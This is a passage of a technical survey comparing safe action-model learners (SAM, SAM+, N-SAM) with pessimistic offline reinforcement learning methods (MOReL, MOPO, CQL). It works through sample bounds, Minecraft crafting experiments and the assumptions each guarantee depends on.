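This number grows only polynomially in the number of facts, although the number of states grows exponentially. But for the truck, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and plans of three steps, it comes to about four trillion trajectories, compared with about 820 from the corresponding formula for fixed effects.

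In the proof, the number comes from three factors. Errors add up over $|F|$ facts and $L$ steps, so each interval may be no wider than roughly $\varepsilon/(2|F|L)$, which is 0.0034 for the truck. Narrowing the interval of a random effect that far takes about 1.26 million trials, which accounts for the factor $|F|^2L^2/\varepsilon^2$. An action may also occur mostly in states where a given fact already holds, so that few of its uses count as trials. This contributes another factor of $|A||F|/\varepsilon$. The last factor, $|A|/\varepsilon$, arises because the action may appear in only a small share of the trajectories.

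With most logs, fewer trajectories would be enough. If every action occurred in every trajectory and each relevant fact was false beforehand half the time, the same calculation would give about 2.5 million trajectories. If, in addition, every effect either always or never appeared, the faster formulas would apply and about 3,800 would be enough. The theorem's bound doesn't include this reduction because it allows for every effect being random. Juba and Stern give proofs but no benchmark experiments, so their paper doesn't show how much data SAM+ needs in a realistic domain.

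The theorem compares SAM+ only with the demonstrators. If they succeed half the time because they choose poor routes, the theorem holds even if SAM+ guarantees a success rate of only about one half. The planner may do better, since it can combine actions in ways the demonstrators didn't.

### Ordinary planners and stricter preconditions

Few planners accept intervals, so Juba and Stern also show how to turn the model into standard PPDDL, which needs a single probability for each effect. They use the midpoint of the interval, or the observed frequency for effects that sometimes appear. This is reasonable only where the interval is narrow, so they add preconditions that forbid the action elsewhere.

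The trick is to require a fact to hold already whenever the log says too little about how the action might bring it about. If the operator used the action in too few states where $\ell$ was false, $\ell$ becomes a precondition. The action then never runs in a state where the poorly known probability matters. For plans of at most $L'$ steps, the minimum number of such states is

$$\frac{8|F|^2L'^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^4\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4|F||A|}{\delta} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{2|F|L'}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2}\ln\frac{2|F||A|}{\delta},$$

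the first for effects that sometimes appear and the second for those that always or never do. SAM's own preconditions correspond to a minimum of one.

For the truck, with the same settings and $L' = 3$, the two thresholds are about 1.26 million and 1,900, which can make an action unusable. Load always starts with an empty truck, so "truck empty" is a precondition. If the arm sometimes fails and the log has fewer than 1.26 million attempts, "truck loaded" also becomes a precondition, and no state satisfies both. Any action that appears fewer than about 1,900 times in the log is also unusable, because each fact and its opposite are false too rarely to be dropped as preconditions.

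Using a single probability instead of an interval also weakens the safety guarantee. According to Juba and Stern's theorem, a plan of up to $L'$ steps is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely to succeed in this model as in reality, but this can't hold for every plan. Suppose 2,000 empty trucks drove from A to B and none arrived loaded. The middle of the interval still gives cargo a 0.16% chance of appearing on the way. If the planner had no other way to load the truck, it would choose this drive, with a small predicted chance of success and a real chance of zero, so no ratio can bound the error. The proof does support a limit of $\varepsilon$ on the absolute difference, because small errors in each probability add up to a small error in the plan's success probability. The intervals themselves avoid the problem because their lower end for an unseen effect is 0.

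Under the matching completeness theorem, the success rate is within $3\varepsilon$ of the demonstrators' for plans of up to $L/\varepsilon$ steps. The theorem gives the same number of trajectories as before, but that number looks too low for this version because the longer step limit raises the thresholds. For random effects, they rise by a factor of 100 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

### Pessimism computed from counts

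Planning for the least favourable model is pessimism in the sense of offline reinforcement learning. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* also calls this pessimism, describing a transition function that always works "against us". The planner optimizes a deliberately low estimate of success, which is lowest where trials are few. MOReL and MOPO use an ensemble of networks to determine where to be cautious, while SAM+ uses the interval.

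An interval's width depends only on the number of trials. As long as the independence assumption holds, all the intervals contain the true probabilities with a known confidence, a guarantee that an ensemble's disagreement doesn't provide. SAM+ thus derives from the log the kind of error bound that MOPO's theorem assumes. It also needs no weight like $\lambda$ to convert uncertainty into reward, because uncertainty already lowers the chance of reaching the goal under the least favourable model.

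The preconditions still close off actions that the log doesn't support at all, so the intervals matter only for those it supports in part.

The weak point of SAM+ is that it pools trials. Suppose the log contains 99 crossings by empty trucks and one by a loaded truck, and all 100 trucks arrived. The single loaded crossing removes "truck empty" from the preconditions, and the interval for the probability of arriving is 0.97 to 1. SAM+ assumes that this probability depends only on the action, not on the cargo, so it applies the same interval to loaded trucks. If the bridge collapses under half of all loaded trucks, the planner will send one across with a guarantee of at least 97% when the true probability of arriving is 50%. This repeats the original bridge error, with a wrong probability instead of a wrong precondition. More crossings by empty trucks would narrow the interval without correcting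 it for loaded ones.

Juba and Stern say that the method extends to probabilities that depend on a small, fixed number of facts in the previous state. If loaded trucks were counted separately, there would be one trial, so the interval would run from 0 to 1 and the guarantee would be zero until more loaded trucks had crossed. But the user must still assume which kinds of dependence are possible, and it may be impossible to refute that assumption from the log.

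### Effects that occur together

Independence itself is often false. Suppose a loaded truck on an icy bridge arrives at C with its cargo 80% of the time, and otherwise slides down to B and loses the cargo. Treat the location as one variable. (Juba and Stern say that SAM+ can handle variables with several values.) With enough data, SAM+ learns correctly that the truck reaches C with probability 0.8 and loses its cargo with probability 0.2. It then multiplies the two:

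| Result | Real probability | Under independence |
|---|---|---|
| At C, loaded | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| At C, empty | 0 | 0.16 |
| At B, loaded | 0 | 0.16 |
| At B, empty | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The estimated probability of a successful delivery is too low, which is merely overcautious. But if the goal were an empty truck at C, the guaranteed probability of success would approach 16%, even though that outcome never happens. The safety theorem doesn't cover this case because the domain violates its assumption. Juba and Stern mention one remedy, merging facts that change together into a single variable, which works when the groups of facts are small.

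In *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, Deng and Juba (2026) drop the independence assumption and instead require each action to have only a few possible outcomes. An outcome is a set of changes that happen together, and it may involve any number of facts. The icy bridge meets this requirement because it has two outcomes. An action that either succeeds completely or leaves everything unchanged meets it for the same reason.

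Learning a distribution over an action's outcomes is harder than counting one fact at a time, because a single transition may not reveal which outcome occurred. If a truck was already empty when it slid to B, the transition doesn't show whether sliding also loses the cargo. The learner has to combine partial observations from different starting states into a single set of outcomes and their probabilities.

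Deng and Juba prove that their algorithm needs only polynomial time and data when the number of outcomes is at most a constant. Both may still grow very fast as that constant increases, because it can appear in the exponent. The learned model permits an action only in states where its predicted dynamics are accurate. They also prove approximate completeness, which means that if the example trajectories achieve goals from some distribution, then with high probability the learned model contains plans that achieve goals from the same distribution.

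The new class leaves out some actions that SAM+ can learn. An action with ten independent random effects has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible outcomes, so it doesn't count as an action with few outcomes, but SAM+ describes it with ten intervals. A class that covered both kinds of action would allow several independent groups of facts, each with a few joint outcomes. In 2022, Juba and Stern asked whether anyone could learn such a class efficiently. They also listed continuous states and changes not caused by the agent as open questions.

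It is also less clear than it first seemed how many real planning problems have few outcomes per action. In the workshop version, Deng and Juba (2023) claimed that the class captures the benchmark domains used in stochastic planning. The 2026 version limits this claim to many of those domains.

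## Learned planning models and offline reinforcement learning compared in Minecraft

In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning, Action Model Learning, and Numeric Planning*, Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of learner on the same expert trajectories and tested them on crafting tasks in Minecraft. A planner using a safe learned model solved almost every problem, while both offline reinforcement learning algorithms failed. Neither algorithm includes any pessimism, so we can infer little from the experiment about how MOReL, MOPO or CQL would have done.

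### Two crafting tasks

The experiment runs in Polycraft World, a modification of Minecraft that began as a tool for teaching chemistry and materials science, according to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023). A program plays by sending commands and receives the state as symbols instead of images. The player's character, Steve, stands in a walled square field with a crafting table and some trees, and can teleport to any cell.

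To make a wooden sword, Steve turns a log into four planks and two of the planks into four sticks, then combines one stick with the other two planks. A wooden pogo stick takes longer. Steve first makes a tree tap from five planks and one stick, and places it on a tree to collect a sack of polyisoprene, a kind of rubber. He then makes the pogo stick from the sack, four sticks and two planks. Crafting is irreversible and wood is limited, so if he turns every plank into sticks, he may never finish.

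Benyamin and colleagues generated 1,000 pogo problems and 200 sword problems for each of three map sizes (6×6, 10×10 and 15×15 cells). They randomly varied the player's position, the trees and the items the player carried. The expert was Metric-FF, a planning program using a hand-written action model. The learners trained on the expert's solutions to four fifths of the problems and attempted the rest, and the researchers averaged the results over five such splits. An attempt succeeded if it reached the goal in fewer than 32 actions.

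### What N-SAM infers from observed quantities

The symbolic learner is N-SAM (numeric safe action model learning), which Mordoch, Juba and Stern (2023) introduced in *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* for states that contain numbers. They raise the same safety concerns that motivate MOReL and MOPO, but point out that an action model can be used for many goals, whereas standard reinforcement learning trains for one reward.

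N-SAM uses SAM's rules to learn yes/no facts. For numbers, it treats the quantities in each state logged before an action as a point, and allows the action only when the current quantities lie inside the convex hull of those points, the smallest convex region that contains them.

Take the tree tap, which really requires at least five planks and one stick. Suppose the log shows Steve crafting it with 5 planks and 1 stick, with 9 planks and 1 stick, and with 5 planks and 5 sticks. The hull is the triangle

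$$\text{planks} \ge 5, \qquad \text{sticks} \ge 1, \qquad \text{planks} + \text{sticks} \le 10.$$

The triangle contains 15 whole-number combinations of planks and sticks, 12 of which do not appear in the log. The first two conditions are real requirements, but the third is false and prevents Steve from crafting the tap with 9 planks and 5 sticks, which is more than enough. A fourth example with exactly those amounts would turn the triangle into a square containing 25 combinations.

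Every point in the hull is a weighted average of logged points. For example, 6 planks and 2 sticks is half of the first logged point plus a quarter of each of the others. If every logged point satisfies a linear condition, so does any weighted average of them, so the action is really applicable throughout the hull. The same argument works whenever the set of permitted states is convex, which includes some curved limits. Mordoch and colleagues prove it for any list of convex conditions that must all hold.

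The hull can include unsafe states when a condition is not linear. Suppose a bridge holds only if a truck's weight times its speed is at most 4, and the log shows crossings at weight 1 and speed 4 and at weight 4 and speed 1. The hull includes the midpoint, weight 2.5 and speed 2.5, where the product is 6.25 and the bridge fails. N-SAM can avoid this by treating the product as an additional variable, which makes the condition linear. But the user must specify in advance how complicated such products can be, and cannot detect a mistake from the log of successful crossings.

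N-SAM learns numeric effects by fitting linear equations to the states before and after the action. In the three examples, the number of planks falls from 5 to 0, from 9 to 4 and from 5 to 0. The only linear formula that fits is "planks minus 5", and it holds exactly throughout the hull. With $n$ quantities, N-SAM needs $n+1$ examples that don't all lie in a lower-dimensional slice, and it forbids the action everywhere until it has them. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* removes this restriction with N-SAM*, which builds the hull inside the slice. From the first two examples alone, N-SAM* would allow the tap with exactly one stick and 5 to 9 planks. The paper proves that no safe learner could allow more from the same log, although its proofs ignore rounding errors.

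SAM's approximate completeness does not carry over to N-SAM. If all the states in which an operator uses an action lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any new point on the circle from all the logged ones, so some linear condition fits the log and forbids the action there. A safe learner must therefore refuse the action in every new state on the circle, however long the log becomes. The hull can also be very restrictive in practice. In a version of the pogo task with six quantities, the model learned from 60 trajectories allowed only 3% of the applicable actions in the test data. N-SAM also made not having a pogo stick a precondition of every action, because each trajectory ended when Steve made one.

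The same paper also tested PlanMiner, an earlier learner of numeric models that does not use the hull and offers no safety guarantee. In the Sailing domain, about 90% of the test actions that PlanMiner's model allowed were applicable, but the plan for every test problem contained an inapplicable action. In Farmland, this was true for 75% of the problems. No plan made with an N-SAM model contained an inapplicable action. PlanMiner's looser models solved more problems than N-SAM's in several domains, including Depots and Rovers, where the errors mattered less. PlanMiner crashed on the pogo task, so there is no comparable figure for Minecraft.

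### Success on the same trajectories

Benyamin and colleagues passed N-SAM's model to Metric-FF, the planner that had also produced the expert's solutions. They compared this approach with behaviour cloning, GAIL, DQN and QR-DQN, which all learn a policy directly. GAIL trains a policy against a second network that tries to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, and QR-DQN is a variant that estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. Both DQN and QR-DQN received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

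GAIL, DQN and QR-DQN "consistently failed" on both tasks despite extensive tuning, and Benyamin and colleagues give no success rates for them. The table shows the percentage of test problems the other two methods solved after training on all the trajectories, up to 800 for pogo and 160 for the sword. The overall figures are averages of the published results, weighted by the number of problems of each length. The longest problems took the expert at least 12 actions for pogo and 5 for the sword.

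| Task and map | Cloning, all | N-SAM, all | Cloning, longest | N-SAM, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogo, 6×6 | 93 | 98 | 78 | 95 |
| Pogo, 10×10 | 60 | 98 | 34 | 96 |
| Pogo, 15×15 | 47 | 97 | 13 | 91 |
| Sword, 6×6 | 96 | 99 | 57 | 100 |
| Sword, 10×10 | 96 | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Sword, 15×15 | 91 | 98 | 20 | 80 |

The gap is wide for pogo on the larger maps and small for the sword. Cloning did better only on the shortest problems on the smallest map, by 99% to 96% for pogo and 100% to 98% for the sword. The last two columns for the sword are based on only 13, 2 and 8 problems for the three map sizes.

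The sword task hardly tests planning. In a two-action solution, Steve makes sticks and then the sword, and in a three-action solution he makes planks first. Only the five-action solutions include a trip to a tree, so Steve could solve at least 93% of the sword problems on each map with what he already carried.

This also helps to explain why cloning learned the sword task faster. With 40 trajectories, cloning exceeded 80% on every map size, but N-SAM did not. With 100, N-SAM had caught up with cloning, and had overtaken it on larger maps. A cloned policy can act in a state unlike any in the log, and its action may well be right, whereas N-SAM first needs examples that widen the hull.

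An earlier workshop paper, *Solving Minecraft Tasks via Model Learning* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues), also tested a simpler pogo task in which the state contained only item counts and no map. In this version, cloning solved the problems after very few trajectories, and N-SAM needed more unless the researchers told it which quantities mattered to each action. With the full map, N-SAM solved the task consistently after a few hundred trajectories, while cloning got worse as the map grew.

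The likely reason is how each method represents the map. N-SAM learns teleporting as a single template with a starting cell and a destination, so each logged teleport is evidence about every teleport. The cloned network has a separate output for each cell, 225 on the largest map, and has to learn when to choose each one from at most 800 demonstrations.

The template also carries over to maps of other sizes. N-SAM trained only on 6×6 maps did almost as well on 10×10 and 15×15 maps as N-SAM trained on those sizes. Benyamin and colleagues didn't run this test on the cloned policy, whose network takes a map of fixed size. They trained it separately for each size, and it still fell from 93% to 47% on the pogo task.

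The success rates count two kinds of failure the same way. If Minecraft satisfies N-SAM's assumptions, plans made with its learned model always work, so its failures on 2% to 3% of pogo problems should be cases where the planner found no plan in time and the agent took no actions. A cloned policy acts on every problem, so when it fails it may have used up the wood.

### Why DQN's failure is weak evidence about pessimism

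Expert trajectories are a poor source of Q-values because each logged state typically appears with only one action, which always leads towards the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state $k$ actions from the goal has a value of $0.99^{k-1}$. A network could match every target in the log by computing this value from the state alone, but the policy would then have no basis for choosing the right action over the 230 others available on the largest pogo map. If a network overestimates any of those others, the policy picks that action, as with the truck's bridge.

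CQL's penalty addresses this problem. On expert data it would push the policy towards the expert's own choices, so it might do about as well as cloning, solving most sword problems and perhaps half of the pogo problems on the largest map. This is a guess, and Benyamin and colleagues did not publish the Q-values that would show whether overestimation caused the failures.

Other results suggest that the lack of pessimism doesn't fully explain why DQN and QR-DQN failed offline. In preliminary experiments, they also failed when they could act in the game and see the results of their mistakes. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves its policy from its own recent attempts, did much better. It solved 68% of 50 pogo problems on the largest map, with up to 6,000 steps of practice on each and a rule against repeating actions that had already failed in the same state. Combining PPO with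 N-SAM and the planner raised this to 84%. Without the planner, using N-SAM's model only to find shortcuts in PPO's solutions, the combination solved 82%. DQN and QR-DQN therefore seem to be weak baselines for these tasks, both offline and online.

The environment suits N-SAM unusually well. The recipes are fixed linear conditions on item counts, actions have no random outcomes, and the learner sees the whole state without noise. The test problems were ones that Metric-FF could solve with a symbolic model, and Metric-FF then solved them again with N-SAM's model. Metric-FF had up to an hour for each pogo problem on the largest map, with time limits set by trial and error. The networks had an easier task in one respect, because they received the type of cell in front of Steve as an input and had only 231 possible actions on that map, while the planner had 51,527 combinations of action and cells.

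### What a fair test would need

CQL already has a version for discrete actions, which Kumar and colleagues used on Atari games. MOReL and MOPO would take more work because their networks predict continuous quantities, such as joint angles, and would need to be changed to predict whole-number counts and the contents of cells. They would also need rollouts that reach the goal, because the only reward is there. With MOPO's usual short rollouts, a failure could come from untrained value estimates at the end of the rollout instead of model error. The planner is given the goal in advance, so the other methods should be given the reward function too.

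Each learner should get the same information about the map. A network that applies the same weights to every cell could learn teleporting once, as N-SAM does, and could run on maps of any size. Benyamin and colleagues note that graph neural networks offer a limited form of this, but they take considerable engineering and often perform worse when the number of objects changes.

The data should include imperfect play as well as expert demonstrations, because a pessimistic policy trained only on expert trajectories has little to gain over imitation. Logs from less skilled players would contain wasted wood and dead ends, from which a Q-learner can learn that some actions are worse than others. These logs would also help N-SAM, because more varied states widen the convex hull, although N-SAM would ignore attempts at inapplicable actions.

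For a fair comparison, researchers would have to choose each method's settings without testing policies in the game, or allow every method the same number of trials. They should also run each method without its caution, for example by removing MOPO's penalty or replacing N-SAM's action model with an optimistic one. Otherwise, a difference in success could come from the planner or the map representation rather than from the caution.

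To measure protection against model exploitation, the test should report refusals separately from failed attempts and compare each plan's predicted value with the value it achieved. A variant of the game in which a recipe breaks N-SAM's assumptions, for example because a tap sometimes fails, would show whether N-SAM's plans fail more or less often than those of a learner without a safety guarantee.

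## What the guarantees share and where they differ

No experiment has yet settled how a safe action model compares with a pessimistic policy, but their theorems can be compared directly because they all use the same short argument. That argument also shows where each theorem depends on something a user can't check.

### One argument behind the theorems

Let $V(\pi)$ be the real value of a plan or policy $\pi$, and let $L(\pi)$ be an estimate that the learner computes from the log. Suppose that $L(\pi) \le V(\pi)$ for every $\pi$, and that the optimizer returns the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $L$. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

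$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi) \;=\; V(\pi) - \big[V(\pi) - L(\pi)\big].$$

The first inequality holds because $L$ never overestimates a policy's value, and the second because no policy has a higher $L$ than $\hat\pi$. The value of $\hat\pi$ is therefore at least that of any other policy $\pi$, minus the gap $V(\pi) - L(\pi)$ by which $L$ underestimates $\pi$. This guarantee is useful only if the gap is small for some good policy. It is usually small for the operator's own policy, since the log records what happened when the operator followed it.

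The argument uses the lower bound only at $\hat\pi$, so the guarantee still holds if a policy that the optimizer rejects is overestimated. For example, MOPO's planner took the roads even when the penalty was too small to keep the bridge plan from being overestimated.

The proofs require the bound to hold for all policies at once, because nobody knows in advance which one the search will select. A bound that holds for each policy separately with 95% probability is too weak. Among 1,000 policies, up to 50 could be expected to have scores that are too high, and a search for the highest score tends to find them.

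If $L$ may exceed $V$ by up to $s$, and the optimizer stops within $\epsilon_\pi$ of the highest $L$, both amounts come off the guarantee:

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\pi) - \big[V(\pi) - L(\pi)\big] - s - \epsilon_\pi.$$

### How each method supplies the bound

For SAM, let $L$ be 1 if a plan reaches the goal in the learned model and 0 otherwise, and let $V$ be the same for the real environment. Soundness means that $L \le V$. The gap $V - L$ is 1 for a plan that works in the real environment but not in the learned model, and 0 for every other plan. The average gap for the demonstrator's plan on a randomly drawn problem is the probability that the learned model blocks that plan. Approximate completeness means that this probability is at most $\epsilon$. If the demonstrator solves every problem and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the planner solves at least 95% of them.

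For SAM+, $L$ is the lowest success probability over all models within the intervals. Juba and Stern show that, for the demonstrators' policies, $L$ is on average at most $\varepsilon$ below the true success probability. If the demonstrators succeed 80% of the time and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the learner is guaranteed to succeed at least 75% of the time. Juba and Stern liken this to the guarantees of imitation learning, except that the learner has to match the demonstrators on many goals instead of one.

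MOPO fits the argument most directly. $L$ is the policy's return in the process with reduced rewards, and the gap is at most $2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, twice the policy's expected penalty.

In MOReL, a policy's value in the pessimistic process can exceed its real value by up to $s$, the sum of the error terms for the starting states and the known region. This error counts twice when the chosen policy is compared with a rival, because the process may overvalue the chosen policy by $s$ and undervalue the rival by $s$. The two error terms therefore have a factor of 4 in the final bound of Kidambi and colleagues, but a factor of 2 in the inequalities it comes from. The loss from entering the unknown region can only lower a value, so it counts once and keeps its factor of 2.

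Subtracting $s$ from every value would turn MOReL's estimate into a true lower bound. This wouldn't change which policy has the highest value, since $s$ is the same for all policies, but it matters to a user who reads the value as a forecast of the return, because over long horizons $s$ can be nearly as large as the whole range of returns.

CQL's lower bound holds for the values of whole policies but not of single actions, and COMBO's holds only for a policy's average value over the starting states. CQL's penalty is zero for a policy that matches the logged behaviour, so its value estimate for that policy differs from the true value only by sampling error.

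All of these theorems therefore promise roughly the same thing, which is to do nearly as well as whoever produced the log.

### The guarantees side by side

| | SAM | SAM+ | MOReL | MOPO | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is bounded | success of a plan | success probability of a policy | expected return, up to slack | expected return | policy's value in logged states |
| Does the bound hold for certain? | yes | with probability $1-\delta$ | yes, if the detector is right | yes, if $u$ is admissible | with high probability |
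| Single runs or averages | every run | average | average | average | average |
| Main assumptions | full observation, fixed effects, preconditions as lists | full observation, independent effects, preconditions as lists | model error at most $\alpha$ on known pairs | $u$ at least the true error on every pair | large enough $\alpha$, every action in each logged state, slowly changing policy |
| Does the usual code meet them? | yes, if the domain does | yes, if the domain does and the planner accepts intervals | no guarantee, uses disagreement | no guarantee, uses predicted spread | only partly, uses deep networks |
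| Settings to choose | none | $\delta$ | threshold, penalty | $\lambda$, rollout length | $\alpha$ |
| Can it return "no plan"? | yes | yes, as a guarantee of 0 | no | no | no |

In this table, "certain" describes two different situations. SAM's bound is certain because a deterministic action has no sampling error. MOPO's is certain only once someone supplies a $u$ that bounds the model's error on every state-action pair, including pairs nobody has tried. An engineer who knows the trucks may be able to judge whether a bridge's rules form a simple list of requirements, but it is much harder to judge whether a neural network's error on an untried crossing is below 0.03.

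The same problem affects the choice of $\lambda$. Yu and colleagues advise raising $\lambda$ above its theoretical value if the practical $u$ underestimates the true error and lowering it if $u$ overestimates the error. For untried actions, though, one can't tell from the log which is the case. SAM has no such setting to mistune, but it also has none that would make it more cautious if its assumptions fail.

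A policy can satisfy a lower bound on average return and still occasionally lose everything. SAM's bound rules this out because every run of a valid plan reaches the goal.

Slack also arises without neural networks. N-SAM, the numeric version of SAM, fits the effects of actions by least squares, so rounding and imprecise sensors can leave small errors. Mordoch and colleagues therefore define safety up to an error $\epsilon$ per action and state that a plan's total error is at most $\epsilon$ times its length. This bound holds only if actions don't magnify earlier errors. If each action doubles some quantity, an error of 0.001 per action grows to about 1.02 after ten actions, about a hundred times the stated limit of 0.01. Errors may also put the plan in a state just outside the next action's preconditions. MOReL's known region has a similar weakness, since small errors at each step add up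 over a long horizon.

### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

A learner that forbids every action is always safe. Mordoch and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the actions' preconditions and effects, a learner cannot be safe and still solve most problems.

Their proof shows that learning preconditions is at least as hard as an older problem, learning a rule from positive examples alone. It treats each example that satisfies the unknown rule as a state in which some extra fact is false. A single action, whose precondition is the rule, achieves the goal of making that fact true, so each example becomes a successful one-step trajectory. A safe model must never allow the action where the rule forbids it, and a model that solves most problems must allow it on most examples that satisfy the rule. A learner that produces a model with both properties has therefore learned the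 rule from positive examples.

Suppose a bridge is open to trucks that weigh less than 3 tonnes or drive slower than 5 km/h. Earlier results show that no learner can safely learn rules of this kind from successful crossings, though the rules are very simple. Rules can be learned if all their conditions must hold and each condition limits a single quantity, as in "under 3 tonnes and slower than 5 km/h". SAM's restriction to lists of requirements is therefore more than a convenience.

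The reinforcement learning methods need an equivalent assumption, such as one about how neural networks generalize, because the log alone can't justify a small $u$ for an untried transition.

### Ice that the log does not mention

Suppose the bridge can carry loaded trucks, but ice closes it on one day in five, and the recorded state contains only the truck's location and cargo. SAM's proof does not apply here because it assumes that effects are fixed and that the state records everything relevant. One successful loaded crossing removes "truck empty" from the preconditions, and the planner then relies on the bridge every day. It predicts a value of 9 for the bridge plan, but the real average is $0.8 \times 9 = 7.2$, less than the 8.1 from using the roads.

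The other methods may do better, depending on how the operator behaved. If the operator tried the bridge without regard to ice and the log records the failures, the ice is a random outcome. A model that learns the observed frequencies gives the crossing an 80% chance of success, and a policy trained on it would take the roads.

This log also refutes SAM's assumption. The successful crossings imply that Bridge has the effect "truck at C", and a failed crossing that leaves the truck at A implies that it doesn't. SAM's algorithm never applies the rule that excludes effects, so a user would have to check for this contradiction separately.

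Now suppose the operator looks at the bridge before choosing a route. Over 100 days with a loaded truck at A, the operator crosses on the 80 clear days, takes the roads on the 20 icy ones, and always arrives. The log contains 80 loaded crossings and no failures. This is confounding, in which something missing from the log, here the ice, influences both the operator's choice and the result.

Because of confounding, every method in the table wrongly rates the bridge plan as the better one. SAM allows the crossing. SAM+ computes a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 1 for the chance of arriving, although the true chance for a truck that ignores the ice is 0.8. The networks in an ensemble should make similar predictions for a crossing that succeeded 80 times, so MOReL treats it as known and MOPO's penalty stays small. CQL favours the bridge because crossing is the most common action in the log,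 and with $\alpha = 0.1$ its estimate is highest for a policy that always crosses. More data of the same kind would only narrow SAM+'s interval around the wrong value.

Few offline methods avoid assuming that there is no confounding. Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification* that even reweighting methods, which evaluate a policy by reweighting the logged outcomes and make minimal assumptions about the environment, require this.

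Ice that lasts causes a different error. Most offline methods make the Markov assumption, which says that the next state depends only on the recorded state and the action. Suppose a closed bridge sends the truck back to A at the cost of one step, and the ice stays all day. A model fitted to the log gives every attempt an 80% chance, including an attempt right after a failure. For a loaded truck at A, it values trying until the crossing succeeds at

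$$v = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0.9\,v \approx 9.76,$$

which is higher than the 9 for the roads. In reality the truck drives up to the closed bridge all day, and the average value is 8.

A policy with a memory could avoid this error by learning that one failure predicts the next, though the log would still have to contain some second attempts. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, studies such policies, which condition on a compressed record of past observations and actions. The experiments use simulated robots whose observations are noisy or sometimes missing. Memory would not solve the problem of the operator who looked at the ice, because a truck that has just loaded has no failed attempt in its history.

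### Models that cannot represent the environment

A model can also fail when the state records everything, if no model in the learner's class matches the real dynamics. Dong and colleagues write that MOPO-style methods assume the class contains a matching model. Their objection applies to the algorithm that people run, because Yu and colleagues justify their practical $u$ partly on the grounds that a network's predicted spread can recover the true randomness when the model class is correct. MOPO's theorem itself needs only an admissible $u$, which could cover errors from a wrong model class.

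One of Dong and colleagues' constructions can be illustrated with ten depots and ten gate codes, where each depot's gate opens only for its own code. The learner's models are too simple to represent this, because each model assigns a code the same success probability at every depot. Fitting such a model to evenly spread data gives every code a 10% chance everywhere, so all plans look equally poor, even though one plan per depot always works.

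The remedy is to choose the policy and the model together. For the plan "go to depot 3 and enter code 3", a model in which code 3 always works is exactly right about everything the plan does, and its errors at other depots don't matter because the plan never goes there. The algorithm computes a lower bound for each pairing of a policy with a model. It starts from the policy's value in that model, then subtracts one penalty for the model's errors on the logged transitions that the policy would visit and another for visits to state-action pairs that are too rare in the log. A model in which code 5 always works doesn't raise the bound for a plan that enters code 5 at depot 3, because the log shows that code failing there. The algorithm returns the policy whose best model gives the highest lower bound.

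The result has the same form as the shared argument, with extra slack for errors that no model in the class can remove. One term in the loss bound is $6V_{\max}\epsilon_\rho/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value and $\epsilon_\rho$ is the smallest average error that any model in the class achieves along the policy's path. If rewards are at most 1 and this error is 0.001, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the term 6, compared with a maximum return of 10. A discount factor of 0.99 makes it 6,000, far above the maximum return of 100, so the guarantee is empty. Dong and colleagues also keep the Markov assumption, so their method wouldn't handle lasting ice.

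### Penalties and goals that are reached once

Juba and Stern object that offline reinforcement learning methods such as MOReL and MOPO "simply charge a penalty for uncertainty", which they say suits discounted rewards better than goals that a plan either reaches or doesn't. They add that it is unclear when a model learned for one goal can be trusted for another.

Discounting distorts such goals. With a discount factor of 0.9, a plan that is certain to reach a goal worth 1 on its 20th action scores $0.9^{19} \approx 0.135$. A plan that reaches the goal on its 10th action with a probability of only 40% scores about 0.155, so the optimizer picks the plan that usually fails. A discount factor of 0.99 reverses the ranking but makes the penalty much larger, because MOPO's standard weight, $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, rises to 99. With an error bound of 0.01 on each of the 20 steps,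 the total penalty is about 18 for a goal worth 1, so nearly every plan would score worse than doing nothing.

The theory behind MOPO allows a better choice of $\lambda$. The standard weight is large enough to cover a policy that collects the largest reward at every step, but when reaching the goal ends the episode, a policy collects that reward only once. All values then lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ can be 0.99 instead of 99. The penalty for the same plan falls from 18 to 0.18, and its score is about $0.83 - 0.18 = 0.65$, which is a valid and useful lower bound.

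MOReL allows a similar change. If rewards are never negative, the dead end can be worth 0 instead of $-\kappa$. A best value of 0 would then mean no plan reaches the goal through the known region, which is close to SAM's "no plan" answer. The poor match that Juba and Stern describe therefore comes largely from the usual constants rather than from penalizing uncertainty.

Their criticism applies better to theoretical work that assumes linear rewards or values. Suppose a value depends on two yes/no facts, "truck at C" and "truck loaded", and equals 1 only if both are true. A linear function that is 0 whenever at most one is true must also be 0 when both are true. Adding a feature for the combination solves this, but with many facts there are too many combinations to list.

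### Using a model for a new goal

Mordoch and colleagues contrast reusable planning models with policies trained for one reward, but offline methods that learn a dynamics model can reuse it too. MOReL's detector and MOPO's $u$ compare the learned transitions with the real ones without involving the reward, so if they are valid for one goal, they are valid for all goals. A user can replace the reward, rescale the penalty and train a new policy on the same model, and the lower bound still holds. Yu and colleagues did much the same for the jumping HalfCheetah.

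The promise of a good result carries over less easily to a new goal. The operator's policy is a good policy to compare against for the original goal, with a small gap, but it may be worthless for a new one, and the policies that would achieve the new goal may pass through regions where the model is poor. MOPO's performance dropped, for example, when the Ant robot had to run at larger angles. SAM's plans are sound for any goal, but its approximate completeness has the same limit. If every logged delivery ended at C, the theorem gives no guarantee about how often the planner can deliver to a new depot.

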